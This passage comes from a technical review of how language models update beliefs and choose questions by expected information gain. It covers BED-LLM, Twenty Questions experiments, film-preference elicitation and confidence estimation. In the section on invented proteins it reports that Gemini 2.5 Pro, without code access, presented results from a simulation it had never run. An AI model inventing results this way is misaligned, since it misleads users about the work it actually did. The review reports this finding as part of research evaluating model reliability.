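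Their experiments used simple random data. In each run of one experiment, a model saw 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, then generated 25 or 100 more. They repeated this many times. The other experiments used numbers drawn from a bell curve and short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases. They checked whether the average prediction drifted, and whether the relation between two generated items depended on how far apart they were in the sequence. For comparison, they ran the same checks on a statistical model that follows Bayes' rule.

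With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian model, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 flips, more models fell outside the range. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on the patient records. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

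Long sequences are a severe test because a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error over 25 steps and a 63% chance over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences. They also acknowledge that their datasets were small and artificial. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

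In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B the same question repeatedly, showing it its earlier answers, and recorded the probability it gave each option. The average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list of earlier answers with five sampled separately from the model removed most of this drift. Additional training also reduced it without lowering accuracy.

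Stable averages are necessary for Bayesian updating but not sufficient. This experiment included no user replies, so a model could pass it and still propose Rosa Parks after a user answers "male". *Martingale Score* (2025) comes closer to that problem by testing whether a model's initial belief predicts how that belief changes during reasoning. Under Bayes' rule, it can't predict the change on average. If beliefs that start high tend to rise further, the model is entrenching its first opinion.

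### Tests with new evidence

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of base models and found that larger and more capable models updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' rule.

Larger post-trained models can update too much. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families 100 coin flips, one per turn, and recorded each model's probability of heads after every flip. If every bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the correct probability is (1 + heads)/(2 + flips), so 15 heads in 20 flips should give 73%. The models usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Smaller models also gave visibly different probabilities when they saw the same flips in a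 single prompt, although under Bayes' rule the probabilities should be the same.

In another task, the models inferred from a user's film ratings which of four types the user belonged to, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions were not reliably better. A travel agent's assistant, for example, may correctly infer what a customer likes and still recommend the wrong hotel.

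When a question has no known correct probability, a model's beliefs can be checked against its own other probabilities. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' beliefs over four fixed hypotheses with those implied by the models' own starting probabilities and reply probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) checks medical probabilities with the averaging rule from the penguin example, and notes that an agent can report its beliefs truthfully even if they are not fully consistent.

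*From Prompts to Posteriors*, the newest and broadest of these tests, first asked three models for probabilities of related events. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a 90% chance that it would close below $140. The second probability can't be higher, because any close below $140 is also below $150. When each question had its own chat, almost every model broke each probability rule tested in more than half of the scenarios. When the questions shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for the newer Gemma-4-31B.

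The test counted any discrepancy, however small, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the conflict between chats may be sampling noise. The result is still a reason not to ask for each hypothesis's probability in a separate call and treat the answers as one distribution. Asking separately for the probability of "yes" under each hypothesis is safer in this respect, because those probabilities, such as 0.9 for the penguin and 0.3 for the horse, don't have to sum to 1.

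The study then tested how models update their beliefs in Twenty Questions. After each reply, the model rated how well each animal fitted all the replies so far. The researchers compared these ratings with those given by applying Bayes' rule to the model's own probabilities for the individual replies. Without reasoning, all five models' ratings diverged widely from the Bayesian ones after a few questions. The probability assigned to the true animal ended more than 30 percentage points below that of a system that updated by Bayes' rule and chose its questions accordingly. With reasoning, the three models that supported it improved greatly, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten replies.

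That game tested only whether the model's beliefs were consistent with each other, so the researchers also built a world of invented proteins in which the correct beliefs are known. The prompt gives all the probabilities needed to calculate them. In one example, the correct belief after a measurement was 96.7% for one protein and 3.3% for another. Gemma-4-31B gave 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and exactly the correct figures with reasoning.

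A harder version has no exact formula and requires simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but without access to code it reported results from a simulation it had never run. It assigned 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When prompted not to simulate, it assigned zero to two proteins whose correct probabilities were 16% and 26%. Under Bayes' rule, no later measurement could have raised those probabilities above zero. Once it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its probability for every protein was within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct value.

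### Training a model to update

Developers can also train a model to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of Gemma-2 9B on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the user preferred. One version was trained on the user's true choices, and another on the recommendations of a Bayesian program.

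The version trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on true choices. The untrained model was close to chance (33%). Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained version. Training on the program's recommendations probably works better, even though they are sometimes wrong, because the user's choice in an early round can be impossible to predict, while the program's recommendation is always the best guess from the evidence so far.

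Training can also make a model write down its beliefs. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a Bayesian program's questions and a written summary of the program's beliefs at each turn. The share of episodes in which the model worked out all three hidden logic circuits rose from 0% to 93%. In a word-guessing game, its average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4. Training on the questions alone worked almost as well for the circuits, where the replies make up most of the answer, but worse where the model had to calculate its decision from the replies. The skill barely transferred to a task left out of the training, so a developer can't assume that a model trained on circuits will update its beliefs properly about diagnoses.

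### Keeping the beliefs outside the model

The method can still work when the model updates its beliefs inconsistently, because the system can do the updating itself. It can store the hypotheses and their probabilities, use the model only to estimate quantities such as the probability of a reply under each hypothesis, and apply Bayes' rule in ordinary code.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that searches for scientific findings, does something similar. In a single diagnostic example testing whether this was necessary, a model that strongly favoured a claim received 25 facts for it and 25 against. Balanced evidence should leave a belief roughly where it was, but the model's probability dropped to 0.51. Calculating the update outside the model, from its earlier belief and the evidence, gave 0.74.

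An external record makes the updates consistent, but they may still be wrong. Suppose the model gives the horse a 0.3 chance of a "yes" when the true figure is 0.5, and makes the same mistake on three questions in a row. After three "yes" replies, the record gives the penguin a probability of 96% instead of the correct 85%.

Newer reasoning models may also need less of this help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* compared Choudhury and colleagues' method with a single prompt that told the model to list possible animals, estimate each question's EIG and ask the best one. Three recent open models identified the animal about as often with the prompt alone. The paper still recommends keeping an explicit record of the model's beliefs, so that they stay consistent from one chat to the next and people can inspect them.

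## What is gained and lost by limiting the possible replies?

A program that keeps its own record of beliefs needs the probability of every possible reply under every hypothesis. A yes-or-no question requires only two probabilities per hypothesis, but nobody can list every reply to "What kind of holiday would you like?", so the program again faces the problems of measuring entropy over free-form answers. One solution is to ask only questions with a short list of possible replies. BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, does this while leaving the hypotheses open-ended.

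### How BED-LLM chooses a question

At each turn of Twenty Questions, BED-LLM prompts the model for a single list of 15 hypotheses that vary in features the replies so far leave open. It uses a high temperature of 1.3. A model tends to repeat a few famous names when it makes separate guesses, but a list lets it avoid repeats because the earlier names are in its context.

The system then checks each hypothesis against all the earlier replies. It gets the model's probability of each reply, assuming the hypothesis is true, and rejects the hypothesis if any probability is below 0.2. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest reply. If too few hypotheses remain, the system asks for more, up to three times. It gives the remaining hypotheses equal weight because the model's own weights are too concentrated on a few of them.

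Next, the model proposes 15 questions that should split the remaining hypotheses about evenly. The system estimates the expected information gain (EIG) of each, asks the one with the highest estimate and records the reply. When only one hypothesis remains, it asks "Is it …?", and a wrong guess uses up one of the twenty questions.

The estimate uses the second form of EIG, which is the entropy of the reply minus its average entropy when the hypothesis is known:

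EIG(x) ≈ H[p̂(y;x)] − (1/N) Σₙ H[p(y|θₙ;x)]

p̂(y;x) = (1/N) Σₙ p(y|θₙ;x)

Here N is the number of hypotheses on the list, and p(y|θₙ;x) is the model's probability of reply y if hypothesis θₙ is true. Because there are only a few possible replies, the system can read their probabilities from the model's token probabilities instead of simulating replies and counting them. The resulting estimator, called Rao–Blackwellised, varies less from run to run than one based on simulated replies.

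In the earlier celebrity example, "Is this person European?" scored 0.80 bits and the question about thrash and death metal scored 0.01. These figures were invented, but probabilities that would produce them are easy to find. Suppose six of the 15 people are European, and the model gives the correct reply a probability of 97.5% for each person. The average probability of "yes" is then about 40%, so the reply has an entropy of 0.97 bits. For any one person the entropy is 0.17 bits, and the difference of about 0.80 bits is the question's score.

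For the metal question, suppose the probability of "yes" is 25% for half of the people and 37% for the other half. The average is 31%, which gives an entropy of 0.89 bits. Knowing the person only lowers the average entropy to 0.88 bits, because the model still can't predict anyone's preference. A "yes" would therefore only slightly favour one half of the list over the other.

Choudhury and colleagues advise averaging over the hypotheses to get the overall probability of "yes", rather than asking the model for it directly. If the model were asked directly, the two entropies in the expected information gain (EIG) would no longer come from one joint distribution, and the score could be negative, although a true EIG never is. For example, if the model gave 95%, the entropy of the reply would be 0.29 bits. If the reply's average entropy given a known hypothesis were 0.5 bits, the score would be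 0.29 − 0.5 = −0.21 bits.

The paper checks in one game whether fifteen hypotheses are enough when the target could be any famous person. The hidden person was the actor Saoirse Ronan. The system scored five questions using up to 85 hypotheses, and the ranking of the questions stayed the same from ten hypotheses onward. The scores themselves needed more hypotheses to settle, so a short list may be enough for choosing a question but not for a rule that compares the score with a threshold.

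### What the filter throws away

The filter is a crude substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose the model gives each of five replies a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under another. Both hypotheses pass the filter and get equal weight. Bayes' rule would favour the first by 0.95⁵/0.25⁵, or about 790 to 1.

The filter can also reject the correct answer. In the earlier game with four animals, an answerer thinking of a horse would call it a strong swimmer 10% of the time. After such a reply, Bayes' rule lowers the horse's probability from 25% to 5%, and later replies can raise it again. BED-LLM instead rejects the horse, because 10% is below the threshold, and will reject it again whenever the model proposes it.

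*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule from an earlier method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, which eliminates a hypothesis as soon as one reply contradicts it. With a known list of 111 animals, objects, places and foods, the method found the target in 60% of games. When it was changed to multiply a contradicted hypothesis's weight by 0.3 and to stop once one hypothesis reached 80%, it found the target in 90% of games, but the average game grew from 7.2 to 12.8 questions. BED-LLM's filter is more lenient than elimination at the first contradiction, so it may lose less accuracy. Nobody has compared that filter with a proper Bayesian update in the same system.

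### Why measure uncertainty in the replies?

Each way of building the joint distribution requires the model to supply samples of one variable and, for each sample, a full set of probabilities for the other. The prior–likelihood pairing samples hypotheses and measures the entropy of the replies, and the data–estimation pairing does the reverse.

Choudhury and colleagues argue that sampling from a complicated space is much easier than measuring entropy in it. For example, a language model can write a plausible paragraph about someone's taste in films, but the entropy over all such paragraphs is hard to estimate and would mostly reflect wording. They therefore recommend measuring entropy on the side with fewer possibilities, which means using the prior–likelihood pairing when the replies are "yes" and "no".

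The earlier example of 32 equally likely animals shows how much this can matter. With entropies measured over ten sampled guesses, the even split scored 0.24 bits and the 8-to-24 split 0.23. Suppose the system instead draws ten animals and uses them to estimate the entropy of the yes-or-no reply. The average scores are then 0.92 and 0.73 bits, much closer to the true 1 and 0.81, and the better question leads by 0.19 bits instead of 0.01. (This assumes that the ten animals are a fair sample of the 32, which a language model's list may not be.)

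The prior–likelihood pairing also keeps the current beliefs independent of the question being considered. In the data–estimation pairing, the current distribution over hypotheses is an average of the distributions after each possible reply, so it can change when the system merely considers a different question. The system therefore has to estimate the distribution's entropy again for each question.

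The recommendation reverses when there are few hypotheses and the replies are open-ended. Suppose a doctor is choosing among four diagnoses and asks the patient to describe the pain. A model can easily generate possible descriptions, and after each one it only has to assign probabilities to the four diagnoses. Measuring the entropy of the descriptions would be much harder.

Choudhury and colleagues give two other reasons to prefer the data–estimation pairing. A developer may have a good simulator of replies that is separate from the model. Or the system may plan to update its beliefs by adding each reply to the prompt, in which case this pairing scores a question by the beliefs the system will actually hold afterwards. But they add that these beliefs may become reliable only late in a conversation, so the prior–likelihood pairing may still lead to better questions early on.

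A developer can also simplify the problem by changing what counts as a hypothesis. A coding assistant that needs to clarify a request could treat either the desired program or its intended output as the hypothesis. The output is usually the better choice, since many programs do the same thing.

### Results in Twenty Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. They used six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large and Qwen2.5-72B. The questioner knew the category but not the list of targets. In the main tests, a second copy of the same model answered the questions. After every reply, the researchers recorded the questioner's best guess without counting it as a question. The questioner succeeded if its final guess was right.

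They also tested versions that each changed one part of the method. These are the success rates for GPT-4o:

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Choosing by reply entropy alone | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Data–estimation pairing | 70% | 55% | 26% |
| Model picks from the proposed questions by its own judgment | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Unfiltered beliefs | 25% | 52% | 19% |
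| Prompting with written reasoning | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Plain prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% |

BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and target set. Its average lead over plain prompting was 40 percentage points.

With only 100 games per cell, the five-point lead over reply entropy with GPT-4o on animals could easily be chance. But the lead appears in every combination, averaging 9 points for animals, 10 for things and 20 for celebrities, so the term for noise in the replies seems worth keeping.

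Success on animals was 23 points lower when GPT-4o chose the question by its own judgment instead of by the calculation. Both versions generated hypotheses and questions by the same procedure, so the comparison isolates the effect of the calculation. The single-prompt results in *From Prompts to Posteriors* suggest that newer models may lose less when they choose the question themselves.

The comparison of the two pairings is harder to interpret. The data–estimation version was 28 points worse on average, and it did worse than plain prompting in four of the 18 combinations. But it also differed from BED-LLM in two other ways. It calculated EIG using a separate prompt that asked for one random person at a time, whose guesses clustered around van Gogh. It also measured entropy over the exact text of each name, without grouping different ways of naming the same person. Either difference, or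 the pairing itself, could have lowered its success rate, so the result fits the argument for the prior–likelihood pairing but doesn't show how much the pairing mattered.

It was also slow, taking over 41 hours to play the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, compared with about two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for plain prompting.

When the model estimates a reply, BED-LLM gives it the hypothesis and the question but not the earlier conversation, on the assumption that the hypothesis contains everything relevant. Adding the conversation lowered success in 13 of 15 comparisons, for example from 84% to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B on celebrities. The assumption would fail for a narrower hypothesis, such as whether a drug works, because earlier results would help predict the next one even for someone who already knew whether the drug worked.

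### Results with film preferences

A person's taste in films is harder to identify than an animal, because nobody can list all the possible tastes, and even someone who knows the person well would be unsure how they would reply to many questions. Choudhury and colleagues created 200 simulated users from real film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. OpenAI's o3 turned each set of ratings into a paragraph describing the user's taste, and another model answered questions as that user.

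The questioner could ask five questions, each with five options. The last option was always "none of the above", so the simulated user never had to choose an unsuitable answer. The hypotheses were also paragraphs about the user's taste, and at each turn the system generated about five of them and compared eight possible questions. After the questions, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each from 1 to 5.

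BED-LLM's recommendations received higher average ratings than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. Choosing questions by reply entropy alone gave no improvement over plain prompting. Choudhury and colleagues explain this with the example of someone's favourite ice cream flavour, which is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films.

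The advantage was smaller here than in Twenty Questions, where plain prompting was a weaker baseline. The same model that answered the questions also produced the ratings, using the same paragraph, so they show that the system recovered some of what the paragraph contained, but not whether the real person behind the ratings would have enjoyed the films. A real person might also answer inconsistently, misunderstand an option or get bored.

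### Later tests on other models

The models in these tests date mostly from 2024, and later results are less favourable. Hartmann and colleagues reimplemented BED-LLM for two smaller Qwen2.5 models, using the same 100 animals and a new list of 100 plants. The larger Qwen2.5-72B answered the questions. Success rates were:

| Model | Targets | Plain prompting | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6% | 19.2% |
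| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8% | 21.0% |

BED-LLM helped in three of the four cases and hurt in the other. In the original tests, Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of the smaller Qwen model, had gone from 8% to 63% on animals. The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Hartmann and colleagues counted a game as a success only if the questioner named the target within its twenty questions, and it could not give its best guess without using one of them. Another possible cause is that a small model was predicting the replies of a much larger one. When the questioner and the answerer are copies of the same model, the questioner's reply probabilities are close to correct by design.

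In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) tested BED-LLM on Gemma-4-E4B, a small 2026 model, with "yes", "no" and "maybe" as the possible replies. BED-LLM did only slightly better than the same model reasoning on its own. In some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning, both in games solved and in information gained per question. They suggest that the model's own hypotheses and reply probabilities were not good enough for BED-LLM's calculation.

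Their alternative trains the questioner in advance, using EIG as the reward. A stronger model, GPT-5, supplies the reply probabilities during training but isn't needed to choose questions afterwards. The trained questioner beat BED-LLM in most categories and took 39 seconds per game, while BED-LLM took about 40 minutes. Hartmann and colleagues, who train a questioner with its own probabilities, also found that BED-LLM was 25 to 36 times slower than their trained model.

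These results weaken the case for BED-LLM as a ready-made tool, but not the reason for measuring uncertainty in the replies. A short list of replies makes their entropy easy to calculate, but the entropy will be wrong if the probabilities are wrong. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate a Bayesian program on tasks where the rules for replies were known. When they varied only how the program chose its questions, the models trained on EIG questions consistently did better than those trained on random ones, so the formula works well when its inputs are accurate.

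### How much a reply can carry

Choudhury and colleagues never tested free-form replies. Their experiments show that BED-LLM can work with limited replies, but not how much the limit costs.

One loss is that allowing fewer replies lowers the maximum EIG of a question. EIG is the entropy of the reply minus a quantity that is never negative, so it can't exceed that entropy, which is at most log₂ k bits with k options. The limit is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question, 1.58 bits with "maybe" added and 2.32 bits with five options. In the worst case, identifying one thing among 1,048,576 therefore takes at least twenty yes-or-no questions, but could take as few as nine questions with five options.

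A question reaches the limit only if all its options are equally likely and the hypothesis fully determines the reply. With four real options and "none of the above", one user in five would have to choose "none of the above". If the four real options cover nearly everyone, the practical limit is closer to 2 bits.

Richer feedback can make a large difference. In one task from Li and colleagues, a player looks for one of 40 five-letter words and, after each guess, sees one of three colours for each letter. There are up to 243 possible replies, so each can provide up to 7.9 bits of information on average. Their Bayesian program needed an average of 2.3 guesses, including the correct one, while any strategy limited to yes-or-no questions would need an average of at least log₂ 40 = 5.3 questions.

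In conversation, offering answer options helps only if the model writes good ones. Arnould and colleagues compared yes-or-no questions with multiple-choice questions whose options the model wrote, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both questioner and answerer. In Twenty Questions, multiple choice shortened the average game from 12.8 to 8.8 questions. The success rate rose from 83% to 89%, although with 111 targets the increase could be due to chance.

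Identifying one of 111 things takes log₂ 111 = 6.8 bits. That averages 0.53 bits per question over 12.8 yes-or-no questions and 0.77 over 8.8 multiple-choice questions, both below the 1 bit that a perfect yes-or-no question can provide. Games run longer partly because the system deliberately discounts every reply in case it is mistaken. The limit of log₂ k bits for a question with k possible replies was not the main obstacle here, and better yes-or-no questions might have saved as many turns as the extra options did.

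In a set of 100 murder mysteries, the success rate fell from 46% to 38% with multiple-choice questions. The difference could be chance, but Arnould and colleagues found in the conversations that the model couldn't write options that excluded each other, which is a likely cause. If a detective asks a suspect "Where were you at nine?" and offers "in the library" and "with my sister", both may be true. The suspect's choice then reveals little, but the system treats it as evidence.

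### When the right option is missing

A list of options may also omit the correct answer. Suppose a travel agent's system asks what a customer means by "somewhere quiet" and offers a beach, a mountain village, a forest cabin and a small island, but the customer wants a city hotel with thick walls. If the customer has to choose from the list, the filter may then reject the correct hypothesis.

Adding "none of the above" prevents this, but that reply may provide little information. For example, there might be 20 equally likely destinations. If each of four options covers four destinations and "none of the above" covers the other four, the question has an EIG of 2.32 bits. If each option covers only one destination, 80% of customers will choose "none of the above", and the EIG falls to 1.12 bits.

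The calculation accounts for this only if the system has hypotheses that the options miss. The probability of "none of the above" is an average over the hypotheses on the list. If they all involve the countryside, that probability is close to zero and the question scores well. If the customer chooses "none of the above" anyway, the filter removes every hypothesis and the system has to start a new list. That is still better than continuing with a wrong list, and the unexpected answer is a useful sign that the hypotheses were too narrow.

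Free text can also contain information that nobody asked for. A customer might answer "a beach, but my mother uses a wheelchair", and a system that records only "beach" loses the more important part. The system could instead let the customer type anything and use the options only to score its questions. Sorting a reply into an option can't add information about the hypothesis, so if the probabilities are right, the score is a lower bound on the information expected from the full reply. The system would still need to update its probabilities on the full text. Arnould and colleagues chose fixed options because exact updating on free-form replies can be intractable.

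### Turning sampled answers into options

*Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely a free-form answer is to be right by turning the model's own answers into a multiple-choice question. The method samples several answers and groups them by meaning. For the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin". The same model then gets the question again with the options Paris, Rome, Berlin and "None of the above". The method uses the probability of an option's token, such as "A", as the model's confidence in that answer.

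Having the model choose from lettered answers avoids two problems with sampled answers. The wording of an answer no longer matters, because the model only has to produce a letter. The model also compares the candidate answers directly, whereas sampling measures its confidence only by how often it repeats an answer.

They tested seven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with eight extra samples per question. The AUROC of the confidence scores was 0.92–0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.82–0.85 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Both steps helped:

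| Version | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.92–0.94 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Every sample is a separate option | 0.87–0.91 | 0.74–0.79 |
| No samples: the model judges its one answer true or false | 0.74–0.89 | 0.61–0.80 |

Without grouping, the probability of a single answer is split between phrasings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". The model also needs the samples, because they give it alternatives to compare with its answer. The full method was competitive even with two extra samples, while some of the other methods needed up to sixteen.

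The confidence scores were also closer to the truth than those of the alternatives. On TriviaQA, the Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.07–0.12, compared with 0.12–0.21 for the true-or-false version. On Natural Questions, they were 0.16–0.18, compared with 0.19–0.25. Semantic entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, also did worse, though it was not designed to be a probability. Some of the models were base models, so developers would need to recheck the scores for a post-trained model. The method also requires token probabilities.

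"None of the above" may be the most useful part for a questioner. When all the samples agree, a model that sees its only answer beside "None of the above" can still give some probability to being wrong, which semantic entropy cannot capture. A system could also weight its hypotheses by the probabilities of the options, instead of equally as BED-LLM does. But Cao and colleagues tested only the probability of the answer being assessed, and this weighting would also need the other options' probabilities to be accurate.

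## What is gained and lost by limiting the hypotheses?

A system can also simplify the calculation by limiting the hypotheses instead of the replies. Entropy is easy to compute over eight listed diseases, but not over every diagnosis a doctor might write down. However, the system then treats anything missing from its list as impossible.

Suppose a system lists eight diseases as equally likely, but there is a 20% chance that the patient has a disease not on the list. The system asks three yes-or-no questions, each splitting the remaining list in half, and the patient answers them all correctly. The computed entropy falls by one bit per question, from 3 bits to 0, so the system stops and reports the one remaining disease as certain. But that answer is right at most 80% of the time, because the system can only choose from the diseases it listed.

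The questions may still have been good, even though the system was wrong about how much uncertainty remained. Suppose the unlisted cases are spread evenly over 16 other diseases, and each question splits those diseases in half too. The true entropy then falls from 3.92 bits to 0.92 bits, so the three questions did provide 3 bits of information.

How often the hypotheses leave out the true answer depends on where they come from. A developer can supply a fixed list, the language model can write a new sample at each turn, a separate statistical model or program can define the possibilities, or a model can learn from past cases.

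### A fixed list

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the questioner a complete list of equally likely hypotheses. The language model proposes questions and sorts the hypotheses by whether they would lead to a "yes" or a "no". After the reply, the system deletes the hypotheses that don't match it.

If each hypothesis determines the reply, the expected information gain (EIG) is the entropy of the split. The method divides the EIG by 1 + |p(yes) − p(no)|/0.4 to penalise uneven splits. The earlier question about hooves, which split four animals 1 to 3, would score 0.36 instead of 0.81. In tests with GPT-3.5, this adjustment changed success rates by less than three percentage points.

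The system simulates both possible replies to each candidate question and the questions that might follow, then chooses the question with the best average total score. With GPT-4, simulating three questions ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 66.1% to 75.2% in Twenty Questions and from 82.6% to 92.5% in medical diagnosis.

Hu and colleagues also tested a version without the list, in which the model wrote its own five or ten hypotheses and replaced them at every turn. These are GPT-4's success rates, with the number of listed hypotheses in brackets:

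| Task | Plain prompting, no list | Plain prompting, with list | Calculated questions, no list | Calculated questions, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common things (111) | 48.6% | 50.5% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| Varied objects (1,854) | 16.5% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, DX dataset (5) | 44.2% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, MedDG dataset | 45.7% | 72.3% | 67.4% | 88.0% |
| Car and laptop faults (153) | 38.4% | 43.7% | 43.5% | 67.3% |

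In four of the five tasks, plain prompting with the list did better than calculated questions without it, though sometimes only slightly. The difference was largest for the five diseases, partly because listing them turns diagnosis into a multiple-choice question that a random guess would get right 20% of the time.

Every list in these tests contained the right answer, so the 97% accuracy applies to a clinic whose patients can have only five diseases, all known in advance. If a fifth of the patients had some other disease, the same system would be right about 78% of the time.

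Even when the list of hypotheses is complete, deleting some can remove the correct one. Hu and colleagues point out that having no fever does not rule out COVID-19. GPT-4 also played the answerer in their tests, and people who checked a tenth of the games found that about 6% of its replies in Twenty Questions were wrong. If such errors are independent, nearly half of all ten-question games contain at least one. Hu and colleagues suggest changing the hypotheses' probabilities instead of deleting them, and *CA-BED* later did this with much better results.

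A fixed list is a good choice when the possible answers are fixed, as when a system must send a complaint to one of twelve departments.

### A fresh sample at each turn

When nobody can write a complete list of hypotheses, the model can supply a sample. BED-LLM uses its 15 filtered hypotheses, and Kobalczyk and colleagues use 20. In their guessing game, the model lists 20 animals that should fit the replies so far. It then checks each animal against every reply, twice, and replaces those that don't fit. Each new reply goes into the prompt for the next list, where all the animals again count equally, so the reply doesn't directly change any animal's weight.

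A sample of twenty animals can be enough to choose a question. To test this, Kobalczyk and colleagues made a separate list of 500 animals and counted how many were still possible after each of the first six questions. Questions chosen using the small samples ruled out more of the 500 than questions the model chose without any calculation. This can work even when the hidden animal isn't in the sample, as long as a question splits the sample in roughly the same proportions as the full set of animals.

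They also tried weighting the sampled animals by the model's token probabilities. After ten questions, the model ranked its guesses, and the score ran from 0 if the hidden animal was missing to 10 if it came first:

| Model | EIG, equal weights | EIG, token probabilities | Model asks without calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.3 | 3.9 | 5.9 |

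Equal weights did better than token probabilities for all three models. For two of them, using the token probabilities was worse than not calculating EIG at all. The test covered only 15 animals and the models are old, but it is direct evidence that a model's probabilities over free-form answers can make its questions worse.

In a second experiment, the hypotheses are programs that might do what a user asked for. Each question is an input, and the user replies with the output the program should give. The system runs every candidate program on the input and groups the programs by output. The entropy over the groups is the question's EIG. After the reply, the system discards the programs that gave a different output and adds the input and the reply to the prompt for the next sample of programs.

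One request was to remove all elements of a list that occur more than once. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, some programs would return only the 3, while others would keep one copy of each number. A single reply about this input shows which behavior the user wants.

On 47 difficult tasks, about 36% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed the hidden tests before any questions. These are the results after four:

| Question | Model chooses | EIG chooses |
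|---|---|---|
| Is this the right output? (yes or no) | 62.9% | 75.3% |
| What is the right output? | 75.1% | 87.2% |

Using EIG and allowing open replies each added about 12 percentage points. Open replies cause no trouble here because a computer can check exactly whether two outputs match. On an easier set of tasks, the same model gained almost nothing from EIG with open replies (83.8% against 83.5%). The simulated user always replied correctly because the replies came from running a correct program.

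The sampled programs can still all be based on the same misreading of the request. If they all keep one copy of each number, they give the same output for 4, 4, 3, 5, 5. That input then has an EIG of zero, so the system has no reason to ask about it. An EIG of zero therefore can't show that the request is now clear, and Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how to decide when to stop asking.

### Features and rules

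A system can cover far more possibilities by building hypotheses out of parts. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) does this for people's taste in news. GPT-4 names ten features of articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance. A hypothesis is a set of ten weights, each describing how much a reader likes one feature. A separate statistical model stores the probabilities of these hypotheses, and GPT-4's ranking only sets how widely each weight may vary at the start.

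Each question asks the reader to choose between two kinds of article, A and B. A hypothesis gives each option a score, which is the sum of the weights of its features. The probability of choosing A is then

p(A) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a hypothesis gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, it predicts a 69% chance that the reader will choose A. The system multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 0.69 if the reader chooses A and by 0.31 if the reader chooses B. It selects the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns that pair into a plain-language question with example articles.

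In the experiment, about 40 people per version answered questions for five minutes and then chose one real article from each of 15 pairs. Given the same questions and replies, the statistical model predicted their choices better than GPT-4 did. It also learned more from the questions it had selected than from GPT-4's either-or questions. However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than either-or questions, whether the statistical model had selected them or GPT-4 had written them. The full system still did best, but its statistical model could not use open-ended replies.

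The ten features stay fixed during the conversation, which Handa and colleagues list as a limitation. If a reader cares only about whether an article is short, and length is not one of the features, no combination of weights can describe that reader. Further questions will only make the system more confident that the reader has no strong preferences.

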